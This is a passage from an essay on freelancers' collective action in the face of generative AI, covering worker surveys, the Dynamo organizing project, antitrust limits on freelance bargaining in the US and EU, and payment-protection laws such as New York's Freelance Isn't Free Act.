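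This evidence weakens the assumption that everybody is selfish, and it gives the translators somewhat more hope. Some would refuse the 40 because it seemed right, as long as they thought others were refusing too. But Ostrom's villagers knew who belonged to the group and could see whose cows were on the pasture. A translator working from home can't see who accepted 40 last week, and a newcomer who has never heard of the agreement can take the job. The Bangladeshi freelancers' five-dollar minimum for logos seems to have failed in much the same way.

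### Using AI and objecting to it

Hasan's interviews also suggest that AI creates a collective action problem of its own. Of the 30 freelancers, 21 used generative AI in their work, including 13 of the 16 who thought it was replacing freelance work. Of the 11 participants in design and media, 10 used it.

Hasan calls freelancers' position the "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up with competitors and works faster as a result, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so prices fall. One participant said that simple jobs such as images and content ideas were now normally free. If all freelancers had held back from using AI, prices might have stayed higher for longer, but one who held back alone would only have been slower than the rest.

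None of the 30 said their own use of AI had lowered their prices, so the interviews show both parts of this pattern but don't prove that one causes the other. Hasan recruited the participants through personal networks and Facebook groups, so they may not be typical. Still, the answers suggest an obstacle that comes before free riding. Olson's farmers all know they want the tariff, but most of the freelancers who saw AI replacing work expected it to hurt other people, and would have little reason to join a campaign against it. The five who included themselves talked about what "we" used to do, which is closer to the shared identity Offe and Wiesenthal had in mind.

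British copywriters seem to object more strongly, but they use the tools anyway. ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) collected 573 answers. It found that 74% of respondents used generative AI in their work, up from 59% two years earlier, and that 35% had a client, colleague or employer who required them to use it. Yet 64% said they would press a button to erase generative AI from the world if one existed, up from 45% in 2025. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% of respondents use generative AI but would abolish it.

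The button is a useful thought experiment because it avoids the problems in the translators' case. One press works for everybody, so nobody has to worry about acting alone or about free riders. In practice, a copywriter can only stop their own use of AI, and the client can then order from someone else. Olson's theory would predict the gap between support for the button and daily use of AI, though a copywriter could also dislike AI for society's sake while finding it useful at work.

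The 64% figure doesn't show support for any particular campaign. ProCopywriters, a British copywriters' association, doesn't know the respondents' motives but suggests they could be environmental, ethical or cultural. A minimum fee for editing AI drafts, for example, wouldn't help someone who objects to AI's electricity use. The sample also includes employed copywriters, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond.

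Freelance copywriters may also have little money to spare for a campaign. Their median income in the survey was £33,000, compared with £48,000 for in-house copywriters, and 51% of the freelancers had received at least one late payment in the past year. Someone in that position may need the 40 in the translators' example for rent.

### Freelancers who talk but don't unionize

The best evidence on whether online contact leads to organization comes from *Workers of the Internet unite?* (Wood, Lehdonvirta and Graham, 2018), which draws on interviews with 107 online freelancers in six Asian and African countries and a survey of 658 people in the same regions. Respondents did work such as writing, translation, transcription and programming. Although 78% rarely or never met other online workers in person, 58% communicated with them at least once a week over the internet or by text message. In Facebook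 groups, they warned each other about fraudulent clients, named those who paid badly and advised beginners on what to charge.

In the survey, 71% of respondents were interested in acting together to raise their pay, and 9% were not. But only 22% wanted to organize a union or workers' association, and 44% did not. Expressing interest in higher pay takes no time or money, whereas a union needs both from its members, so the gap fits Olson's theory. There are other explanations too. Some interviewees thought unions in their countries were corrupt, some feared a union would lead to higher taxes, and many liked to think of themselves as entrepreneurs. Of those surveyed, 94% wanted to be their own boss.

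The 22% isn't especially low for these regions. Wood and colleagues put the median share of workers in unions at 21% across the countries there that report it, and think the true figure is lower. But the online freelancers had no union to join. None of the interviewees belonged to one in connection with their online work, and the researchers found no union that had tried to recruit online freelancers with services designed for them.

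Many respondents also doubted that joint action could succeed, and 43% felt that clients could easily replace them. A Kenyan translator and transcriber explained that if unionized freelancers in Nairobi refused a rate, the platform's clients would take the job to Nigeria, Gabon or the Philippines. Cheaper workers limit what these freelancers can demand, as the machine does in the translators' example. Many of them already felt this limit when the fieldwork took place in 2014 and 2015, long before ChatGPT, and AI has since lowered it.

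The Facebook groups could not easily have overcome this, because most admitted only people of one nationality who shared a trade or a platform. Awesome Transcribers Kenya had 39,100 members, but transcribers in Manila belonged to other groups. Freelancers with good reputations also passed jobs on to those without, which made them their colleagues' clients. Freelancers readily taught newcomers the trade, though each newcomer was another competitor. This generosity resembles the cooperation Ostrom described, but it makes it harder for freelancers to control who does the work and at what price.

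Freelancers do cooperate well on smaller things. Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers*, cite earlier research that found a cooperation rate of about 85% among Upwork freelancers. Two people who share a project fit Olson's description of a small group, since each sees what the other does and both get paid when the project is finished. After design sessions with 27 freelancers in 2024, Imteyaz and colleagues warned that AI tools built for individual productivity could erode this cooperation by giving freelancers fewer reasons to ask each other for help.

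App-based drivers also work alone, yet Dubal reports in *Gig Worker Organizing for Solidarity Unions* that they held a coordinated strike across several countries on 8 May 2019. But they were striking against the same two companies, Uber and Lyft.

### Dynamo

Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online market for very small jobs, such as labelling a picture or filling in a survey, for which clients often pay a few cents. *We Are Dynamo* (2015), by Salehi, Irani and colleagues, describes an attempt to help the site's workers, who call themselves Turkers, act together. The researchers spent a year talking to Turkers and then built a website with them, called Dynamo, where any member could propose an idea and the others could vote on it. An idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favour and more for than against.

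Much of Dynamo's design addressed Turkers' fear that Amazon would suspend the accounts of troublemakers, ending their income from the site. To join, a worker completed a task on Mechanical Turk to prove they were a Turker, and received a one-time code. Dynamo then gave them a random name, such as "light_dragonfly", and kept no record linking that name to their Mechanical Turk account.

In six months, 470 Turkers registered and proposed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. The more successful one began when an academic researcher inserted false ratings into Turkopticon, a tool Turkers use to rate clients. Angry workers responded by writing guidelines for academics on fair pay, privacy and other matters. By the time the paper appeared, 171 Turkers and 45 researchers had signed. The campaign changed how a few clients behaved, as some academics began to cite the guidelines in their tasks.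 But the guidelines were not binding, so they were not comparable to deployment rules.

In the other campaign, Turkers wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, to show that real people did the work. Twenty-one posted their letters publicly, and *The Guardian* covered the story. An organizer reported that two writers received personal replies and that one of them got what they asked for. This fell short of a hearing in the strict sense, because Amazon did not agree to listen to Turkers before making decisions.

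Salehi and colleagues saw both campaigns nearly collapse, and attributed this to stalling and friction. The campaigns stalled when the next step was unclear or too much work and members drifted away. The guidelines sat half-finished for weeks until one Turker spent twenty hours completing the draft. Friction arose when somebody attacked the plan without offering a better one. Some Turkers feared that publicity would attract lawmakers and put the site at risk, while others thought higher pay would drive clients away. Decisions that ended a stall tended to cause friction, and people who feared friction did nothing, which caused another stall.

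The researchers kept the campaigns alive through a lot of patient work. They set deadlines for arguments, drafted missing sections and offered to withdraw them, found journalists, and restated angry messages as proposals that people could accept or reject. This worked because Turkers had come to trust them over many months. Salehi and colleagues concluded that such work can't be turned into software and does not scale. Olson expected contributions of this kind to be scarce, and here a university research project supplied them.

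Dynamo then hardly grew. According to Harvard D3's *Is Amazon's Mechanical Turk breaking down?*, Amazon shut down the account that the campaign used to verify Turkers, so new members could no longer join that way. Wood and colleagues noted that by October 2017, 184 workers had signed the guidelines, 13 more than in the paper, and about 30 had taken part in the letter campaign. More than 500,000 workers had registered on Mechanical Turk, though far fewer were active.

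Turkopticon spread much further. About 7,000 workers had installed it after four years, and around 35,000 after eight. It takes little effort to use and helps workers immediately, because they can check a client's record before accepting a task. Most can read the ratings without ever writing one, so there are many free riders, but a minority of reviewers is enough to make the tool useful. An experiment by Benson and colleagues, which Wood and colleagues cite, suggests that clients with bad reputations waited longer for workers to complete their tasks. Even so, a Turkopticon organizer told Computer Weekly that the group still could not reach every worker on the platform. Some Turkers whose accounts Amazon had suspended over a payment problem might never have learned that they could get them back.

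## When the law lets freelancers bargain together

The 1,000 translators in the earlier example might manage to refuse the lower rate together if they had a conditional pledge and a benefit for members. The law would treat their refusal as a strike if they were employees, but because each of them runs a separate business, a court could find that they had formed a cartel.

### Why a union resembles a cartel

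A cartel is a group of competing sellers who agree on what to charge or how much to sell. Buyers can't get a better price from a rival, so they pay more or go without. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. American courts hold price-fixing illegal per se, so sellers can't defend themselves by showing that their price was fair. According to an abstract by the law professor Hiba Hafiz, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Hafiz on an Institution-Focused Labor Exemption* (2026), workers who aren't employees risk court orders, criminal penalties and treble damages (three times the other side's loss) when they organize.

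Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and the Labor Cartel*, points out that workers who refuse to work until their wages rise behave, in principle, like manufacturers who refuse to sell until the price rises. Early courts treated unions as cartels. Unions were the defendants in twelve of the first thirteen successful Sherman Act suits, according to the 2025 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice.

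Congress responded with the labor exemption, which shields workers' organizing and bargaining from antitrust liability. The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labor is not an article of commerce, but courts read it narrowly and kept stopping strikes. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in most "labor disputes", which it defined as controversies over terms or conditions of employment, whether or not the two sides are employer and employee.

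Freelancers can therefore escape the cartel rules in two ways. They can become employees, who are clearly exempt and whose employer must also bargain with their union, or they can remain independent and obtain their own exemption. The second route only removes a prohibition, so a publisher that receives a lawful joint demand from independent translators can still ignore it.

The publisher may even have a legal reason to do so. The Clayton Act protects labor but doesn't mention businesses that sign agreements with workers. In the *Jewel Tea* case of 1965, as Hovenkamp explains, the Supreme Court filled that gap by exempting both sides of a collective agreement on wages, hours and working conditions. But the Court was protecting the bargaining process that labor law sets up for employees. It is much less certain that a publisher signing a fee agreement with freelancers would get the same protection,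 so its lawyers would probably advise against becoming the test case.

### Selling labor or selling fish

Courts have struggled mainly to decide whether independent people are selling their labor or a product. The standard precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Columbia River Packers Association, Inc. v. Hinton* (1942), about fishermen on the Pacific coast. Their union, which was affiliated with a national federation, bargained with fish processors over the price of the catch. The fishermen also owned or leased their boats, worth between $100 and $15,000. The Court held that a disagreement over the price of fish was not a labor dispute, and observed that the fishermen wanted to remain independent businessmen.

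Three years later, in *Ring v. Spina*, a federal appeals court in New York likewise refused the exemption to the Dramatists Guild, a playwrights' group whose standard contract set minimum terms for theatre producers, because the dispute concerned the sale of a finished product or rights in it. The precedent is awkward for literary translators, who usually deliver a complete manuscript and license the rights to a publisher, quite possibly one in New York.

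A group of horseshoers lost a similar case in another appeals court in 1965. They chose their own hours, owned their tools, worked for many clients and charged an agreed price per horse, and they boycotted people who did not use union horseshoers. An association of freelance copywriters with a rate card works in much the same way.

The most helpful decision for freelancers came in 2022 from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and much of New England. Thirty-seven jockeys in Puerto Rico had refused to race in a dispute over pay and safety, and racehorse owners sued them for organizing a boycott. The lower court ruled that the jockeys could not use the labor exemption because they were independent contractors. The First Circuit reversed, reasoning that what mattered was whether the dispute concerned payment for their labor. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.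 The Authors Guild's *FAQs on the Rights of Creators to Act Collectively* summarizes the test as requiring a labor organization to act during a labor dispute, on its own and in its own interest.

Commentators dispute how far the ruling reaches. Hovenkamp thinks its limitation to workers who supply only their labor "severely narrows its reach", and notes that an Uber driver also supplies a car. Hafiz complains that the First Circuit gave no principle for distinguishing disputes over wages from disputes over the price of goods or services. The Authors Guild worries that the emphasis on labor could exclude people who license their work.

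Under the jockeys' test, AI might improve some translators' legal position while reducing their income. A translator who corrects a publisher's machine drafts, in the publisher's software and for an hourly fee, supplies little besides labor. A translator who writes a new version of a novel and licenses it for a share of the sales resembles the playwrights. No court has ruled on either, but the translator correcting machine drafts seems to have the better argument for a right to bargain collectively.

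Freelancers can also sometimes bargain through an employees' union. In *American Federation of Musicians v. Carroll* (1968), the Supreme Court let a musicians' union set terms for independent bandleaders because they competed with its members for work. Independent contractors can thus count as a "labor group" where they affect the jobs or wages of unionized employees. Freelance designers who do the same work as an advertising agency's unionized staff might qualify, but a translator whose publishers employ no translators has no such union to join.

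### Lawyers and interpreters

Two cases show how regulators dealt with people who sold services rather than goods. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in the District of Columbia stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. The courts could not function without them. The city gave in within weeks, and the FTC then filed a complaint.

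In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that lawyers had unlawfully restrained trade by boycotting work together to get higher fees from the city. An appeals court had thought the boycott might deserve protection as political speech, and had wanted proof that the lawyers had market power. The Supreme Court rejected both points by six votes to three, holding that every price-fixing agreement among competitors poses some threat to the free market. The majority stressed that the lawyers were seeking money for themselves, unlike civil rights campaigners who had boycotted white merchants. The lawyers had been free to lobby the city for higher fees.

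In 1994, two American associations of interpreters settled FTC charges that they had fixed fees. The International Association of Conference Interpreters fought the FTC's charges against it, arguing among other things that it was a labor organization, and lost in 1997. The FTC condemned its minimum daily rates and its rules on payment for travel and other expenses, but was more lenient about its rules on team size and the length of the working day, which it did not regard as price-fixing. Those rules also protect listeners, because interpreters who work alone for hours make mistakes. This suggests that translators could more easily defend a joint standard on how much machine output one person can check in a day than a joint fee for checking it.

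### The FTC changes its position

In January 2025, the FTC (2025) announced that it would no longer challenge independent contractors who act together for better pay and conditions for their labor. Its legal argument relied heavily on the fact that Congress never excluded independent contractors from the labor exemption to antitrust law. Congress did exclude them from the National Labor Relations Act in 1947, after the Supreme Court had extended that act to some newspaper sellers in 1944. The FTC also cited a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court found that "contracts of employment" in a 1925 law had meant any agreement to perform work.

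Case law supports the critics. The Federalist Society's *Parting Shots*, published that week, argued that the FTC's theory contradicted about a hundred years of decisions. The Supreme Court, for instance, wrote in a 1981 footnote that a party claiming the exemption must not be "an independent contractor or entrepreneur". The FTC correctly replied that this remark did not affect the outcome, but lower courts tend to take such remarks seriously.

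The statement itself leaves many freelancers out. The FTC accepted the fishermen's and playwrights' cases, but wrote that the exemption would often not cover highly paid professionals who run their own businesses or people who sell finished products. It also warned that private claimants could still sue, so a publisher or translation agency could take an association to court even if the FTC considered it exempt.

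The commissioners approved the statement three to two, six days before Donald Trump's inauguration. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to an outgoing administration announcing policy it would not be in office to carry out. He did not discuss whether independent contractors qualify for the exemption.

Ferguson became chairman of the FTC soon afterwards, but the statement still appears to stand. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission policy statement clarifying antitrust liability exemption for independent contractors*, an entry in a database of regulations, lists it as adopted. The FTC has withdrawn other documents from that period, including a 2021 statement on health apps that it called obsolete in September 2026, as MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026) reports. Law360's *FTC Focus*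 (2026), which reviews the Biden-era policies that Ferguson's FTC has kept and dropped, does not mention the labor statement. Neglect is a weak basis for a strike fund, since the FTC could end the policy with a new announcement at any time.

Federal agencies may soon issue new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for comments on guidelines to replace those they withdrew in December 2024, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC invited views on "labor collaborations", among other subjects. Yun (2026) responded in *The Fine Line Between Collaboration and Collusion* that roughly a third of cartel cases have historically arisen from the activities of associations, and that there is too little existing guidance on group boycotts. Clearer rules, even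 strict ones, would help freelancers' associations, because at present a cautious lawyer has to advise against almost everything they might do together.

### Permission from a state

American states can also permit what federal antitrust law would otherwise forbid. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited the supply of raisins to keep prices up, because Congress had aimed the Sherman Act at private conduct, not at state governments. Later decisions set two conditions for private parties who rely on this "state-action immunity". The state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition. To prevent states from simply licensing cartels, it must also actively supervise the result, so officials must review the prices and have the power to reject them.

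Seattle tried to use this immunity in 2015 with an ordinance that let drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft choose a representative to negotiate their pay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that the ordinance failed both conditions. Washington State had authorized cities to regulate taxis and similar services, including passenger fares, but it had not authorized drivers and companies to negotiate the fees between themselves. The city, not the state, would also have supervised the agreements.

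Both defects concern who passed the law, so a state legislature could avoid them, as some have since done for drivers. A state could do the same for illustrators or translators, with an agency that approved each fee agreement. But translators, unlike drivers, don't have to be near their customers, so a New York publisher bound by a state-approved fee for translators in Oregon could hire one in Ohio instead.

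### Europe's tests

EU competition law also treats self-employed people as businesses by default. The case that loosened this rule began with a collective agreement for Dutch orchestras. It set minimum fees for substitute musicians, including self-employed ones, who were to get at least 16% more than employed substitutes. The Dutch competition authority objected, and the musicians' union, FNV Kunsten, went to court.

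In 2014, in a case about substitute orchestra musicians, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a union negotiating for genuinely self-employed people acts as an association of businesses, so its agreement can break competition law. The agreement is exempt if the workers are "false self-employed", meaning that their situation is comparable to that of employees. The signs include working under the client's direction on time, place and content, bearing none of its commercial risk, and forming an integral part of its business. A Dutch court later found that the substitutes met this test, which seems hard to avoid in an orchestra, where players cannot choose when to start.

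The European Commission went further in its September 2022 guidelines on solo self-employed people, the EU's term for freelancers. The guidelines create two kinds of protection. The first covers people the Commission considers comparable to workers, whose collective agreements fall outside the cartel ban. This group includes people who earn at least half of their annual work income from one client, work side by side with the client's employees, or work through digital labor platforms.

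The second is the Commission's promise not to intervene when other solo self-employed people bargain with a much stronger client. The Commission presumes that a client is stronger if it has at least ten staff or an annual turnover above €2 million, or if it negotiates as part of a body representing a whole industry. Like the FTC's statement, this promise does not bind national courts.

The three invented freelancers would get different results under these tests. The copywriter, who earns a sixth of their income from each of six clients, is not dependent on any of them, but can bargain alongside others with every client that has ten or more staff. The translator's three publishers are probably all large enough too. The graphic designer gets no protection when bargaining with a bakery that has four employees. This is consistent with the guidelines' reasoning, because the bakery may be the weaker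 side.

Ireland had already taken a simpler approach. In 2004 its competition authority had acted against an agreement on fees between the actors' union and advertising agencies. A 2017 law then exempted voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists from the ban. Unions can ask the minister to add other groups of workers who are false self-employed or "fully dependent", meaning that their main income comes from no more than two clients. The list gives certainty to the groups on it, but it does not include translators or illustrators. The Commission planned to review its own guidelines by 2030.

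### Should the ban apply to freelancers?

Supporters of the ban argue first that freelancers who agree on prices make the public pay more. This is sometimes true. The District of Columbia's taxpayers paid for the lawyers' victory, and a publisher whose costs rise may raise the price of its books or commission fewer translations. The Supreme Court does not require the harm to be measured in each case, reasoning that measurement takes long trials and price-fixing is very rarely justified. That rule is reasonable for cement makers, but when it is applied to people who can barely organize, the harm it prevents would seldom be large.

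Supporters of an exemption answer that freelancers face clients with great buying power. Suppose a single publisher buys all translations from Finnish, and each one is worth 100 to it. Three translators will accept no less than 40, 60 and 80 respectively, and the publisher must offer all of them the same fee. Hiring one at 40 leaves the publisher 60, hiring two at 60 leaves it 80, and hiring three at 80 leaves it 60, so it hires two. If the three translators jointly insist on 80, the publisher does best by hiring all of them. Their pay rises, and readers get three books instead of two.

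This works only because there is one buyer. If many publishers competed for the three translators, they would already have bid up the fee, and a joint demand for more than 100 would end the commissions. There is evidence of buying power in parts of publishing. In 2022 a federal judge blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would have reduced competition for books with advances of $250,000 or more. But few translators receive such an advance, and a copywriter who can choose among thousands of small businesses is far from dependent on a single buyer. The Authors Guild claims that monopsonies, or dominant buyers, control distribution in many creative industries, which is more plausible for novels than for logos.

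AI weakens both arguments, because a publisher that can use a machine's draft will limit what it pays translators, however well they organize. A translators' cartel could therefore raise fees less, which reduces both the harm to the public and the benefit to translators.

Some opponents also doubt that freelancers want to bargain collectively, and often cite California. Assembly Bill 5, in force from January 2020, presumed that workers were employees for purposes such as the minimum wage and unemployment insurance. To rebut the presumption, a client had to show that it did not control the work, that the work lay outside its usual business, and that the worker had an independent trade. A magazine can't easily argue that writing lies outside its usual business. The law exempted freelance writers only up to 35 pieces a year for each client, which a weekly columnist would exceed by September.

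Vox Media announced in December 2019 that it would end contracts with about 200 freelancers, most of whom wrote for its sports site. The American Society of Journalists and Authors and a press photographers' association unsuccessfully sued the state, arguing that the law restricted their members' speech. But the legislature dropped the limit in September 2020 and extended the exemption to translators and illustrators who met certain conditions. App companies had to seek their exemption from voters through a ballot measure, Proposition 22.

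These writers were fighting compulsory employment, which is different from collective bargaining. California's law did not give them bargaining rights under the National Labor Relations Act, a federal law with its own definition of an employee. So their campaign is good evidence that many freelancers don't want to be employees, but poor evidence on whether they would like to negotiate together.

The Authors Guild wants freelancers to have collective bargaining rights without becoming employees. It set up and leads Creators Together, a coalition of associations of writers, photographers, illustrators, songwriters and others, to campaign for these rights. Its main objection to employee status is copyright. American law treats anything an employee creates as part of the job as a "work made for hire", which belongs to the employer, so a novelist or translator who became an employee would lose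 the rights they depend on for income.

The coalition has drafted two bills. One would exempt creators from the antitrust rules. The other would add "professional freelance creators" to the National Labor Relations Act, with the same rights as employees to organize, bargain and take joint action. The Authors Guild's *Collective Bargaining* also explains the group's support for the PRO Act, a broad labor bill that the House passed in 2021, on condition that writers keep their copyrights and don't become employees under other laws. These are the positions of associations, whose members joined because they already believed in acting together. In the survey by Wood and colleagues, far more online freelancers wanted joint action on pay than a union, which suggests that the exemption would find wider support than the union rights.

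Business groups also claim to speak for freelancers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the Labor Department's new contractor rule partly because, it said, the rule would help sole proprietors stay in business. Firms that hire contractors also gain from the rule, so the endorsement is weak evidence of what sole proprietors want.

### Refusing to correct the machine

Suppose an association of freelance literary translators wants to resist AI post-editing. Its options differ in legal risk, and the American column below assumes that no court has yet accepted the translators' claim to the labor exemption.

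| What the translators do | United States | EU, under the 2022 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone to refuse post-editing | Lawful | Lawful |
| They lobby for a law that limits or labels machine translation | Lawful | Lawful |
| They agree on a minimum fee and negotiate it with a large publisher | Probably price-fixing | Protected from the Commission |
| They refuse that publisher's work until it negotiates | Probably an illegal boycott | Protected if necessary and proportionate |
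| They refuse work from every client that uses AI, with no talks planned | Probably an illegal boycott | Not protected |

The American translators would face the same problem as the trial lawyers if they called their refusal a protest about literature rather than money. The lawyers argued that they were protecting their clients' right to a proper defence, but the Supreme Court rejected this because the lawyers also stood to gain. Translators who refuse to correct machine drafts hope that publishers will pay for human translation instead. Their best chance would be to have the case heard in the First Circuit and show that post-editors sell only their labor.

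In the EU, what the translators demand matters more than why they refuse the work. The guidelines protect a joint refusal to work as part of bargaining over working conditions, so the translators need to make a demand of a publisher, such as an hourly fee for correction. A demand that the publisher stop using AI on all its books, including those that none of them would have translated, is harder to describe as a working condition. Translators in Britain can't rely on the guidelines because the country left the EU before the Commission adopted them.

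An Irish association could safely organize the same refusal among freelance journalists whose editors send them AI drafts to correct, because the 2017 law lists journalists. Its translator members would first need the minister's approval, and a translator who earns equal amounts from three publishers would not count as fully dependent.

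## What freelancers' unions and associations have won

Freelancers' organizations rely heavily on lobbying, legal advice and contract templates, which need no exemption from antitrust law. The Freelancers Union, an American nonprofit, lobbies for freelancers in every trade and offers them benefits. Professional associations such as the Authors Guild, Britain's Society of Authors and the French literary translators' association ATLF each serve a single profession with advice and campaigns. Some trade unions, including journalists' unions in Finland and Croatia, also negotiate freelancers' pay with clients.

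### Members and money

The Freelancers Union, which doesn't bargain with clients, claims more than 500,000 members on its *Policy Advocacy* page. Joining is free, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would give up a day's pay for a campaign. ProPublica's *Freelancers Union Inc*, a digest of the organization's tax filings, shows revenue of $1.48 million in 2024, or about $3 per member, and a wage bill of about $560,000. Revenue was $8.7 million in 2013, mostly from services, when the organization owned an insurance company for New York freelancers. The insurer closed at the end of 2014, and by 2016 the Freelancers Union reported zero service revenue.

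The Authors Guild is smaller but does more for each member. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Guild had 17,500 members, and its lawyers handled 1,884 requests for help, about one for every nine members. Its charitable foundation raised more than $3 million. The Guild can't make publishers offer better contracts, but it can threaten those that break them, and in 2025 it sued TouchPoint Press for not paying authors.

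A trade union has more power over a client if it also represents the client's employees, because they can strike and the client has to deal with the union anyway. Freelancers who join such a union gain some of that power.

### The Freelance Isn't Free laws

The Freelancers Union's best-known victory is New York City's Freelance Isn't Free Act, which took effect in May 2017. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *5-Year Report on NYC's Freelance Isn't Free Act* (2023) sets out its rules. A client must put a contract in writing if it is worth $800 or more, alone or together with the freelancer's other contracts for that client over 120 days. The contract must state the services, the fee and the payment date. If it gives no date, the client must pay within 30 days after the work is finished. Clients may not demand a discount in return for paying on time, or retaliate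 against freelancers who exercise these rights. Freelancers who sue and win can get double damages and their legal fees.

The city also created an unusual complaint procedure, in which the department forwards a freelancer's complaint to the client, who has 20 days to respond. If the client doesn't respond and the freelancer sues, the burden of proof shifts from the freelancer to the client. Clients responded to 74% of complaints. A legislature could apply the same penalty to clients that ignore questions about their use of AI.

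Between July 2018 and June 2023, the department received 2,542 complaints, 86% of them about late or missing payment. At least 773 freelancers reported recovering money, $2.9 million in total and about $3,800 each on average. One graphic designer emailed a client that she would seek double damages in small claims court, and the client sent the missing $1,400 within the hour. But 49% of the 263 freelancers who answered a follow-up survey had received nothing. Of the 42 who went to court, 31 had received nothing, though they probably faced the most stubborn clients, and some of their cases may have been unfinished.

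The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 829 complaints in 2025. The city has 1.3 million freelancers, according to Levine's *DCWP Commissioner Levine Delivers Remarks to Freelancers Union* (2026), so fewer than one in 1,500 complained. Late payment is surely more common, since half of the British freelance copywriters in the ProCopywriters survey had been paid late within a year. Fear of losing a client may explain part of the gap. About 19% of the 2025 complaints alleged retaliation, up from 8% in an earlier five-year period.

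The city can also sue clients that break the law repeatedly, and these cases have produced the largest payments. L'Officiel USA, a fashion magazine publisher, agreed in 2023 to pay more than $275,000, twice what it owed, to 41 writers, illustrators, designers and others. In 2026 the city secured over half a million dollars from Splashlight, a creative production company, for 350 freelancers. Levine, who runs the department, told the Freelancers Union that Splashlight had fulfilled fewer than 20% of its freelance contracts on time. The law had been in effect for years, but Splashlight did not pay promptly until the city investigated.

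Several states followed New York City with laws that cover contracts worth a minimum amount over 120 days, which varies by state. Illinois was first, and its law, which took effect in July 2024, covers contracts worth at least $500, according to JD Supra. New York State's governor vetoed a bill in 2022, citing its cost, but signed a new version in 2023. The Authors Guild had backed the bill, according to Publishers Weekly. The state kept the city's $800 threshold, while California set a $250 threshold in a law that took effect in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Competing Laws Jam Up Hiring Independent Contractors*.

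None of these laws governs how clients use AI. A client that replaces its copywriter with a language model complies fully if it pays the last invoice on time. The laws do make it easier to use contract clauses about AI, because a freelancer with a written contract can include them in it. In practice, though, freelancers may not get a written contract. In New York City, 207 of the complaints from 2025 alleged that the client had failed or refused to provide one.

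The Freelancers Union wants to extend these payment rules. Its *Freelance Platforms* (2026) reports complaints about frozen accounts and withheld money on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and argues that the marketplaces should have the same obligations as clients. A New York City Council member has proposed a fund through which the city would pay freelancers in place of their clients. The union's *Freelancing and the A.I. Revolution* calls for mandatory AI labels, money for retraining, and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, among other measures. All of these are requests to lawmakers rather than attempts to negotiate with clients.

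### Freelancers who bargain

Freelance translators in Croatia have negotiated directly with a client, the public broadcaster Croatian Radiotelevision, whose programmes they translate. The broadcaster largely ignored them until they formed a branch within the Trade Union of Croatian Journalists. The branch has been negotiating continuously since then and has raised the translators' rates, according to Pehar in *From Freelance Work to Artificial Intelligence*, a report on an April 2026 conference in Warsaw. They could become the first freelance translators in Croatia with a collective agreement.

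Pehar belongs to the same union and doesn't give the size of the pay rise, so the success may be smaller than it sounds. Still, the translators have most of the advantages that the copywriter with six clients lacks. They work for one large organization, which cannot easily pretend that somebody else sets the rates, and they joined an existing union instead of having to build one. The branch has found private companies much harder to influence. It now plans to press translation agencies jointly with unions and associations from neighbouring countries, which could make it harder for an agency to move the work across a border.

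The Croatian translators have reached the third degree of voice, bargaining, at least in practice. Pehar doesn't mention any negotiations about AI. If the broadcaster started using machine-made subtitles, the branch would have an established way to raise the matter, but its leverage would depend on how well the subtitles worked without correction.

Finland's union of journalists approached companies one at a time after employers' associations consistently refused to sign collective agreements for freelancers. By the end of 2025 it had ten agreements in printing and media. Under these, any pay rise for employees must also raise freelance rates, so freelancers gain from the employees' ability to strike. The union also recommends a fee of €500 or more, but this does not bind clients, and many freelancers receive significantly less, according to Pehar.

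In a Dutch case that Pehar mentions, employees supported freelancers because low freelance rates threatened the employees' own jobs in the long run. Staff writers at a magazine might help freelancers resist replacement by AI for the same reason, since management could replace the staff next if it meets no resistance.

In Lithuania, independent actors can't strike and employers refuse to negotiate, yet voice actors collectively won higher fees. Voice acting is a small trade in a small country, which fits Olson's view that small groups organize more easily. Clients also needed Lithuanian speakers, so they could not simply move the work to the Philippines.

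The closest American equivalent is the Freelance Solidarity Project, a division of the National Writers Union for freelancers in digital media. It asks publications to agree to minimum terms for everyone who freelances for them. No law requires publications to recognize the project, so this approach works best with editors who already sympathize. A joint minimum fee would also raise the antitrust problem that the playwrights and interpreters faced, though terms about prompt payment or AI disclosure would probably carry less risk.

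### Clauses about AI

Freelancers who can't negotiate together can still ask for the same terms separately. At a Freelancers Union event in May 2026, a panel on AI advised freelancers to use their contracts to ask for information about how a client might use their work for AI, control over that use, and payment for it. The first two are requests for notice and consent, which are forms of voice, while payment would only be compensation.

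The event also produced legally riskier advice. According to the Freelancers Union's *5 takeaways from this year's Freelance Isn't Free Day* (2026), freelancers can raise everyone's pay by sharing their rates with each other. Publishing survey averages is common, but if competitors exchange current prices and then charge the same, a court could treat the exchange as evidence of price-fixing.

A model clause, such as the Authors Guild's on machine translation, gives a freelancer a strong form of voice if the client accepts it. But the association that writes the clause is not a party to the contract, so each freelancer has to negotiate for it alone. A bestselling novelist can probably insist on it, but a copywriter paid by the piece probably has less bargaining power, because the client would have to change its standard contract for one product page.

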